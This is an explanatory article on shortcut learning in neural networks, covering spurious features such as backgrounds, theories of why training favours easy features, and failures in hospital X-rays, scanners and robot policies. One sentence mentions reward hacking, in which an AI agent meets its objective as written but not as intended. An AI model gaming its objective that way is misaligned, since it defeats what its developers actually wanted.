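# Shortcut learning in neural networks and whether human-like biases reduce it

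## What a shortcut is, and the two meanings of bias

Shortcut learning is a common failure in machine learning in which a model learns a rule that works on the data its developers used to train and test it but fails on other data. The rule fails because it relies on the wrong part of the input, as when an image classifier recognises cows by the grass under them. Researchers had long described such failures as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped them under one name. One family of proposed remedies gives networks some of the preferences that people have, on the reasoning that people seldom make such mistakes. Whether this works is an empirical question, but "shortcut" and "bias" each have more than one meaning, and the meanings are easy to confuse.

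### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. In a neural network, the label depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start these at random values, feed in labelled examples, measure the error with a loss function, and repeatedly use an optimisation algorithm to adjust the parameters slightly so that the loss shrinks. The examples don't include the reason a picture is labelled "cow", so the network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss.

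Developers check the result on examples held back from training. They usually choose these at random, so the training and test sets have the same mix of animals, places and cameras. This is an in-distribution test, often called "i.i.d." in the literature. It can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training examples, but not that it has learned a misleading pattern present in both sets.

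*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this point with MNIST, a popular dataset of handwritten digits. The original collectors gathered digits from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST then shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers, which discarded information about which patterns stay stable from one writer to the next. Real-world data is not shuffled this way, and a model in use encounters new places and new cameras. Any such difference between the training data and the data a model encounters later is a distribution shift. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test imitates such a shift by taking examples from another source or by deliberately changing which features appear together.

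### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Arjovsky and colleagues also supplied the usual version of the cow example, which is a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. The animal's shape is a core feature, meaning that it defines the label or at least stays tied to it across settings. The ground is a spurious feature, meaning that it is correlated with the label in the training data but the correlation does not hold elsewhere. "Grass means cow" is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails where the intended rule would still work.

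Suppose 95% of the cows in the training data stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A rule that uses only the ground correctly classifies every cow on grass and every camel on sand, but misclassifies every cow on sand and every camel on grass. Its accuracy is therefore *m*, the share of images in which animal and ground match. A rule that uses the animal's shape and misclassifies 10% of images on either ground has an accuracy of 90% for any *m*.

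| Share of matching images | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |

At a 50% match, the background rule does no better than a coin toss, and at 5% it does far worse. The shape rule is more accurate when the match is below 90%. But an in-distribution test has the same 95% match as the training data, so a developer who chooses by test score will choose the background rule.

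Using both cues doesn't help the learner either. The two rules disagree on 14% of all training images, with the background right on 9.5% (0.95 × 0.10) and the shape right on 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). To maximise training accuracy, the learner should follow the background whenever the rules disagree, which is the same as using the background rule alone. The 95% is the background's predictivity, which together with availability (how easily a network can extract a feature) shapes what training favours.

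Average accuracy can also hide complete failure on some groups of images. When the images are grouped by both label and background, the background rule scores 100% on two of the four groups and 0% on the other two, even when its overall accuracy is 95%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the model handles worst. Here it is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the shape rule. This measure can expose a shortcut without a new data source, provided the test set contains enough of the rare combinations and records which group each image belongs to.

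Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. A rule based only on the background would have scored zero on that group, so the network must also have used features of the bird, which shows that reliance on a spurious feature can be partial.

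Nobody ran the cow and camel experiment, though some papers cite it as real. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, credits Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) with training a network to tell the two animals apart in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. For cows, Beery and colleagues offer only anecdotal evidence from three photographs, which they ran through a commercial tagging service. The service identified the cow on an alpine pasture with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for one seaside photograph included no animal at all, and for the other the most specific animal label was "mammal".

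Beery and colleagues ran their experiment on images from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes, at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A network misclassified 19% of the images from sites it had trained on and 41% of those from new sites. When they cropped the images to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. The gap shrank, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, so scenery can't be the whole explanation.

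### Four levels of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues use a toy problem to place shortcuts within a nested set of decision rules. A network has to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

The widest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel. A smaller set within it contains the rules that solve the training images. Some of these overfit, meaning that they fail on new images of the same kind. The rules that also pass an in-distribution test form a smaller set still. For stars and moons, this set includes at least three rules, which classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). The innermost set contains the rules that also work out of distribution,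 and only this last requirement separates the intended solution from the shortcuts. Randomising the objects' sizes makes the pixel count unreliable, and moving the objects does the same for location. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on the problem, and it used location. When they controlled for location, its accuracy fell to chance.

Geirhos and colleagues found the same pattern outside computing. Rats in a maze once appeared to tell subtle colours apart, though a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best, because they were smelling the paint. (The story rests on a researcher's recollection of the early 1990s, confirmed by email.) The second example is invented and compares two students, Alice, who has spent weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, and Bob, who has learned the chapter by rote. A multiple-choice question about the number of Hannibal's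 elephants favours Bob. Each test was a fair measure of the ability only as long as there was no other way to get the right answers. Geirhos and colleagues adapt an old maxim from animal psychology to say that a network shouldn't be credited with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score.

A model can do poorly out of distribution for reasons other than a shortcut, so a low score alone does not prove one. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) addresses this problem for robot controllers that receive a camera image and a written instruction. In training, each task comes with its own irrelevant visual cue. The test pairs the instruction for task A with the cue for task B. Besides successes, the study counts the episodes in which the robot attempts task B. This count distinguishes following the cue from failing for other reasons.

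People also speak of a shortcut when an AI agent cheats by meeting its objective as written but not as intended. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses this as reward hacking, which differs from relying on a spurious feature.

### Who decides what is spurious

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) build this into their definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They start from the task and identify which input features are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other feature counts as spurious, however strong it is, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on one. If the task were to sort bird pictures by habitat, the water would be a relevant feature and the plumage a spurious one.

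They also distinguish two origins of such correlations. The correlation between waterbirds and water exists in the world, because waterbirds spend more time near water. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling. Better data collection would remove the second correlation but not the first.

A more statistical definition comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the target *y* that the core part lacks; in deployment, it carries none:

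$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(deployment)}$$

The cow example fits this exactly at a 50% match. At 5%, it doesn't quite fit if the core part is an imperfect reading of shape, because the ground again helps predict the label, but in the opposite direction.

The two definitions differ on a model that sorts birds by background and is used only where the background gives the right answer. It takes a shortcut under Steinmann and colleagues' definition, but not under Tanaka and colleagues', because the background stays informative. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field still has no unified formal definition, and offer one in which a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature. They prove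 that, if a core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to it. This definition seems too broad to single out cases like the grass.

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 287 papers by why they called a correlation spurious, allowing more than one reason per paper. In statistics a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but only 4% of the papers relied on causation. The more common reasons were that the correlation fails to generalise (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%), or is not one a person would use (18%).

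A correlation can be useful for prediction without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of the tidal range and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, but one could still predict the tide from the moonlight fairly well. Whether a correlation generalises also depends on which new conditions someone chooses to count, because no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset.

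The 18% matter most for any attempt to reduce shortcuts with human-like preferences. If "spurious" means "not what a person would use", then a network that becomes more human-like relies less on spurious features by definition. An experiment can test that claim only if it identifies spurious features without comparing the network to humans, for example by checking whether accuracy holds under a stated distribution shift.

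### Inductive bias and cognitive bias

In the star and moon example, shape, location and pixel count all fit the training images, and the network learned to use location. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. Every learner needs some inductive bias, because without any it would have no grounds for classifying a new picture when some of the rules that fit its data give "star" and others give "moon". Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, trace this argument to work by Mitchell in 1980. They add that no single inductive bias suits every task.

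Inductive bias can be as simple as assuming that a straight line separates two classes, or that neighbouring points belong together. In a neural network it is harder to identify. Geirhos and colleagues list the architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method as sources. Their toy problem shows how much the architecture alone can matter. The network that learned location was fully connected, with a separate weight for each pixel position. The design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, would have prevented that shortcut.

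In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from some standard of rational inference. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes them as predictable errors that can result from heuristics, which are simplified strategies for making judgements. People overrate the accuracy of their own judgements, for example, or look for evidence that agrees with what they already believe. The standard of rationality is open to dispute. According to the same review, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who founded this research, took too narrow a view of what counts as rational and set people artificial problems on which they were likely to seem wrong.

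Fabi and Hagendorff distinguish inductive and cognitive bias from "bias" in fairness research, where it means an algorithm's unjust treatment of people. The question of whether human-like biases reduce shortcut learning covers both inductive and cognitive bias. People's preference for shape when recognising objects is an inductive bias, and it need not be irrational. Neglect of base rates (how common a thing is to begin with) is a cognitive bias, and by the rules of probability it is a mistake. Fabi and Hagendorff propose building error-prone cognitive biases into learning algorithms as inductive biases. Like a preference for shape, these would influence which rule an algorithm learns when several fit the training data, and they could favour a rule based on the animal or one based on the grass.

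## Why training settles on the easier feature

Any human-like bias that developers add to a network has to compete with the preferences that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, already produces. A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. At each step, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the model's error times the feature's value. A feature with larger values therefore gets larger weight changes, and each unit of weight also moves the output further. If two features are equally informative but one has values 64 times as large as the other's, that feature's contribution to the output at first grows 64 × 64 = 4,096 times as fast.

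The slower feature can still catch up. A linear model trained for long enough with squared error loss makes the same predictions whatever the scale of its features. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether the slower feature also catches up in neural networks. They built artificial data for which they could calculate how much a classifier should rely on each feature.

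### Predictivity and availability

Each example in these data has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a potential shortcut $z_s$. Within a class, both numbers follow a bell curve with variance 1, and they correlate with each other:

$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{bmatrix} \Big|\, y \sim \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{bmatrix} \right)$$

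A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. It depends only on the class mean μ, and it rises as a larger μ moves the two classes further apart. In the main experiments, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9, which requires a mean of 1.282. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 has a mean of 1.036. Within each class, the two features have a correlation of 0.6.

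The best classifier for such data is a weighted sum of the two features. Because the features overlap in what they reveal, each one's weight is its own mean minus the part that the other feature already accounts for:

$$w_c \propto 1.282 - 0.6 \times 1.036 = 0.660, \qquad w_s \propto 1.036 - 0.6 \times 1.282 = 0.267$$

The core feature should therefore count about 2.5 times as much as the shortcut. The core feature alone gives 90% accuracy, and adding the shortcut in the best combination raises this to only about 90.7%.

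Hermann and colleagues convert the two numbers into a list of 100 input values, which the network receives instead of the numbers themselves. The conversion determines each feature's availability. Amplification raises availability by multiplying a feature by a constant before adding it to the input. It represents a feature that has a wide range of values or appears in many places at once. Nesting lowers availability by first passing a feature through one or more layers of a random network. These layers scramble the feature without destroying any information, so a classifier has to undo the scrambling to use it.

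Amplifying the shortcut does not change the best classifier's decisions. If the shortcut is 64 times as large, the classifier needs 1/64 of the weight on it, so the ratio of the other feature's weight to the shortcut's rises from 2.5 to about 158. Any extra reliance on the amplified shortcut must come from the network or its training, not from the statistics of the data.

Hermann and colleagues measure reliance by testing a trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and comparing its answers with those of a rule that uses only one feature. The score runs from −1 for a network that follows only the core feature to +1 for one that follows only the shortcut. Shortcut bias is the network's score minus the best classifier's score. In the worked example, the best classifier scores about −0.67, so a network that used both features equally would have a bias of 0.67. A positive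 bias means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the best classifier does, though it may still rely more on the core feature.

### What the trained networks did

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues plot the decision boundary for one example, in which the bias was 0.53.

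They then fixed the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85 and its amplification at 64, a setting that had already produced a bias, and varied the size of the network. Deeper networks were more biased. With equal predictivity and an amplification of 32, networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) had a larger bias than networks with linear units and the same starting weights. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification, in that networks favoured a lightly scrambled feature over a heavily scrambled one of the same size.

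In pictures, area is the equivalent of amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on the images. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's. This may partly explain why networks rely on texture and on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does.

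Experiments on Waterbirds were consistent with this. The bird's predictivity was held at 0.99 while the background's varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell far more steeply than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing its colour all raised that accuracy. These changes didn't affect the background's predictivity, so predictivity can't explain the gains.

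### When every cue predicts equally well

Saying that networks use a feature because it is more available is circular if the only evidence of its availability is that networks use it. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) looked for a separate measure of availability in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They named their test WCST-ML after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to check how easily a person switches from one sorting rule to another.

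Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on images of simple objects that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In these images, all four cues always indicated the same class. Every object in the first class might be a small red triangle at one angle, for instance, so any one cue was enough for perfect accuracy. They then tested the networks on all the other combinations, where the cues indicated different classes.

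Three different designs (a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer) all followed colour almost perfectly. For the feed-forward network and the transformer, accuracy on each of the other cues was at chance, or one in three. The ResNet also picked up a little of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking of cues hardly changed over ten random starting points. When Scimeca and colleagues left out colour, size took its place.

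They then estimated how complex each cue is by finding the smallest ResNet that could learn it alone with under 1% training error.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

The order matches the order in which the ResNet tends to rely on the features. It measures only what is simple for a ResNet, not simplicity in general, though colour also comes first for the other two designs.

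Scimeca and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of solutions that use each cue. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the training images perfectly, and far more of them seem to use colour than orientation. To test this, they took networks that had learned to use one cue, shifted the parameters by varying amounts, and trained them again on images in which all cues agreed. Networks that started from a colour solution returned to colour even after a large shift. Those that started from shape, size or orientation drifted towards colour as the shifts grew. Shape solutions withstood larger shifts than size solutions did, even though the ResNet tends to learn size rather than shape, so the number of solutions doesn't explain the whole ranking.

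The same experiment on photographs of faces gave a less clear result. When ethnicity, gender and age all agreed with the label, networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. But the three cues together did not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images where the cues agreed, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled.

### Why linear networks escape

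Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of training in very wide networks. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are. In a wide enough network, it barely changes during training, and the prediction for a new input depends on how similar that input is to each training example. The kernel can be split into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network will have removed only 37% of its error on the slower pattern by the time it has removed 99% on the faster one.

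The test for bias is whether slightly rescaling one feature changes the function a network learns, ignoring the function's overall size. For a linear network on the two-feature data, the kernel has only one eigenfunction that matters, a weighted sum of the two features. Rescaling a feature in the training data multiplies this function by a constant without changing its shape. By this test, the linear network is not biased toward the larger feature.

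A ReLU network's kernel has two eigenfunctions that matter. One is the same weighted sum, and the other depends on the length of the input and on the square of a cosine. Rescaling a feature changes the two by different amounts, so the mixture changes and the learned function takes a new shape. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be each feature's amplification multiplied by its class mean. The network's sensitivity to feature 1 then exceeds its sensitivity to feature 2 by

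$$5670 \cdot \frac{(p_1 p_2)^8}{(p_1^2 + p_2^2)^9} \cdot (p_1^2 - p_2^2)$$

The last bracket determines the sign. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and class mean, so a large enough amplification always makes up for lower predictivity. With the means from the worked example, an amplification of only 1.24 would be sufficient.

That figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because the proof uses an approximate kernel and assumes that each class forms a very tight cluster, whereas the classes in the experiments overlap. The difference between the features also doesn't appear until the ninth derivative. The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the bias but is little help in estimating its size.

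The assumption of tight clusters also hides something about linear networks, according to Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They study data made up of several clusters, some large (cows on grass) and some small (cows on sand). In the simplest case, where the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the weight that a trained linear network gives to cluster *k* has the size

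$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma_k^2$ its spread. Suppose one cluster holds 45% of the data and another 5%, with centres at distance 1. With a spread of 0.01, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.83. With a spread of 0.5, they are 0.47 and 0.09, so the large cluster's weight is about five times the small one's.

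So a linear network can rely heavily on a shortcut. The two results are compatible because Lim and colleagues' formula describes the best linear fit to the training data, while Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as reliance beyond what the training data justify. A linear network with no shortcut bias by that definition will still fail on images of cows on a beach.

Lim and colleagues also tested larger networks. In a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on a set of celebrity portraits, labels based on the shortcut aligned better with the fastest-learned patterns than the true labels did. This comparison is somewhat circular because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions. A cleaner test used handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner that correlated with the label. As the patch grew from one pixel to seven by seven, it aligned more closely with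 the fastest-learned patterns.

### Simplicity, starvation and margins

Researchers had proposed several explanations before Hermann and colleagues separated availability from predictivity. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) found that networks favour features with a linear relation to the label over those that need a nonlinear transformation. Until then, theorists had mostly welcomed simplicity bias because it helped explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples still do well on new data. Scimeca and colleagues point out that the two views are compatible, since simple rules, including shortcuts, tend to keep working on more data of the same kind.

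Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) proposed gradient starvation to explain why a network that has learned the feature favored by simplicity bias learns little about other features. When a two-class classifier is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, an example's influence on the next training step is proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, where the margin *m* measures how far the output lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. An example with a margin of 0 has an influence of 0.5. Once an easy feature has pushed the margin up to 4, the influence is 0.018, and the example contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature. In this account, a feature's "strength" determines whether it dominates, but Hermann and colleagues object that strength conflates how predictive a feature is with how available it is.

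Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!*, attribute shortcut learning to the solution that cross-entropy training approaches. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the margins after every example is classified correctly. For a linear model, this leads to the solution with the largest margin for a given size of weights. A feature with large values needs less weight to produce the same margin, so it can keep a large share of the weight even if the core feature alone would classify every training example correctly.

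In all three accounts, a network can neglect a useful feature without losing training accuracy. The accounts differ on whether the cause is the kind of function that networks find easy, the competition during training, or the loss function. The evidence suggests that cross-entropy isn't necessary for the bias, since Hermann and colleagues found theirs with squared error. Lim and colleagues reach the same conclusion by studying a remedy that penalises large outputs to stop margins from growing. They prove that, for a linear network, a very strong penalty yields the same balance of features as squared error, which still favours the larger clusters.

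### A proof for one nonlinear task

Kernel arguments treat a network's features as fixed, but real networks change their features as they learn. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) drop this assumption and follow a two-layer ReLU network through all of training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

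Each input is a list of *d* values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule known as XOR. Neither value predicts the label on its own, because each is +1 equally often in both classes. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share of examples. The remaining values are noise.

In a brief first phase, the part of each unit that responds to the shortcut takes on the sign that helps to predict the label, then grows exponentially. The part that responds to the XOR rule can also grow exponentially, but the additional push that starts its growth is smaller by a factor of about the square root of *d*, which is 100 for an input of 10,000 values. Soon the network's answer is just the third value. In the second phase, which takes up most of training, the examples that fit the shortcut have large margins and little influence. The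 shortcut part now grows more slowly and the XOR part nearly stops growing, which is a proven case of gradient starvation.

According to the theorem, after as much training as would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This holds only if the exceptions become vanishingly rare as *d* grows.

For a fixed share of exceptions, *q*, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised model of a single unit. In the model, the shortcut part stops growing when the pull of the exceptions balances the pull of the other examples. The XOR part then grows at a steady rate of $2q(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$ and eventually overtakes the shortcut part. The table applies their formulas to an XOR part that starts at a size of 0.01. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

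| Share of exceptions | Growth rate of the XOR part | Time until it overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | about 400 |

The simulations partly support this. In one run with 10% exceptions, the XOR part stayed strongly suppressed, so the idealised model may be optimistic. With more exceptions, several units learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps. Other units kept the shortcut, and the network ended up as two separate subnetworks, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature.

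### Where in the network the shortcut sits

A network that relies on a shortcut may have lost the core feature, or it may still compute the feature but not use it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) separated these cases by training different parts of a network on different data. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some on images with a spurious feature and others on matching images without one. They trained all the blocks at the same time so that each could adapt to its neighbours.

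Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18 to classify small photographs with a handwritten digit blended into a corner. The digit matched the label in 127 of every 128 training images. The network misclassified 25.3% of test images in which the digit was uninformative, compared with 4.3% for a network trained on clean images. When they combined five blocks trained on the spurious images with a final layer trained on clean ones, about three quarters of the additional errors disappeared. Across four network designs and three datasets, with a spurious feature this frequent, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of what they call core feature forgetting. The earlier layers evidently still contained most of the information about the core feature.

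These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before they were trained on data with the spurious feature. They therefore already had core features, while the network in the XOR proof had to learn its core feature from scratch. The figures may understate how much a network fails to learn without this earlier training.

The layers that encode the spurious feature vary between experiments. Tsoy and Konstantinov say in summary that shallow layers mostly encode it, and a small vision transformer encoded the corner digit mainly in its second and third blocks. But on the celebrity portraits, where hair colour was the label and gender the spurious feature, 59% to 65% of the encoding was in the fifth of the six blocks in every design. No single block explained all the errors in any experiment.

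### Learning rates and batches

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects how much a network relies on spurious features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at a range of rates, up to the point where training broke down. They report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that higher rates reduced this reliance on artificial data, altered images such as coloured digits, Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits. Large learning rates worked at least as well as changes to the batch size, several standard penalties on the weights, and a loss function designed to emphasise difficult examples.

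Their explanation begins when the network has learned the shortcut and gets the exceptions wrong. A large learning rate makes the parameters and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily. Suppose 2.5% of the training examples are exceptions to the shortcut. If the margin is 2 on the other examples and −2 on the exceptions, the exceptions make up 30% of the total loss. At margins of 6 and −6, they make up 98%. The exceptions then dominate training, much as if they had been given more weight.

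Cross-entropy thus gives little weight to examples that the shortcut already classifies correctly, so they contribute little to learning the core feature. It gives more weight to the exceptions, which the shortcut gets wrong. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, the networks in which exceptions reached the largest share of the loss at any point in training were also the most accurate on test data without the spurious correlation. This correlation across training runs is what the explanation predicts, but it does not prove the mechanism.

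Smaller batches also seem to help, perhaps because they make training noisier. Li and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits and found that colour dominated early in training and the digit's shape later. Reducing the batch size lowered the shortcut bias, while adding random noise to the images raised it. They also offer a proof that full-batch gradient descent eventually favours the shortcut, while small-batch training favours the core feature. The proof assumes that the network contains one subnetwork for each feature and that every training example supports one or the other.

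In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, the shortcut also prevails under batch training, though the batches are large and there are almost no exceptions (examples the shortcut gets wrong). Barsbey and colleagues saw a higher learning rate improve results on digits and altered images with training sets that contained 2.5% or 10% exceptions. Without exceptions, the shortcut would get every training example right, and a higher learning rate would have nothing to amplify.

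## When shortcuts fail and when they keep working

A network that relies on a spurious feature fails only when that feature's correlation with the label weakens or reverses. Even then, it does not fail if it has also learned the core feature and gives it enough weight to compensate. Researchers have documented such failures in medicine, robotics and language. In some experiments they varied the correlation, and the same network succeeded on some tests and failed on others.

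### Hospitals and scanners

An early medical example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. The images also carried traces of their origin, such as the metal markers technicians place beside the patient, and a network could tell the two hospitals' images apart almost without error.

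The usual measure in this field is the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Sorting the pooled images by hospital alone would give 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two, but only 0.815 on images from a third, Indiana University. When Zech and colleagues chose the training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well at Indiana as on new images from the two training hospitals. Making pneumonia ten times as common at one training hospital as at the other raised the score on images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

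Hospitals differ in patients, staff and equipment all at once. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) isolated a much narrower difference, that between individual machines of the same model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. The machines differed slightly in noise, laser energy and broken sensors. Even after Bender and colleagues corrected the visible artefacts, a network identified which machine took an image with an AUC of 1.0. With all the wavelengths, it still reached 0.98 from a patch three millimetres square, about 1% of the image.

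They then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. In one training set, the scanning machine and the disease had a correlation of magnitude 0.5. If each machine had produced the same number of scans and half the people were sick, 75% of the people scanned on one machine would have been ill, against 25% on the other. The resulting network did well on test sets with the same correlation or a stronger one, and got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and then reversed. When the correlation in training was perfect, the networks' answers depended only on the machine.

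A network trained on data without the correlation performed about equally well on every test set. Its training images contained the same fingerprints, so a detectable fingerprint does no harm unless it predicts the label. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that the patient's sex can act as a shortcut in the same kind of imaging, in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*.

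Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have built a screening tool on this distinction. The tool, G-AUDIT, examines a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how it scores each recorded attribute twice. Utility is the amount of information that the attribute carries about the label, and detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. They are close relatives of predictivity and availability. For 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign, some of the scores were:

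| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Drenkow and colleagues had resized all the images to the same resolution, so the original height must have left some other trace, probably of the camera or the clinic. They estimate that a model relying on such an attribute could lose about 0.2 in AUC in the worst case, based on planting an artificial attribute of equal utility in the data. The estimate doesn't show that any particular model relies on image height. *Data AUDIT* (2023), the tool's forerunner, offers more direct support. It planted artefacts of varying strength in medical images and compared the screening results with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models.

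The method also found risks in data other than images. In doctors' notes, the clinical specialty was more informative about two of three kinds of stigmatising language than the patient's race or sex was. In intensive-care records, many of the attributes that were easiest to detect were missing values, such as a temperature that was never taken.

G-AUDIT can only assess recorded attributes. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of its developers, gives the example of rulers. Cancer clinics often photograph lesions next to a ruler to track their growth, so a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer. But a patient's smartphone photograph has no ruler. If the dataset doesn't list which images contain rulers, the audit will miss this cue unless another recorded attribute, such as the clinic, correlates with it.

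### Robots that follow the camera

Pooling data from several sources causes similar trouble in robotics. Generalist robot policies are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many groups train them on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three such policies in a simulator. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a can of Coke. The training data included both tasks, but in separate parts recorded by different teams with their own robots, rooms and cameras.

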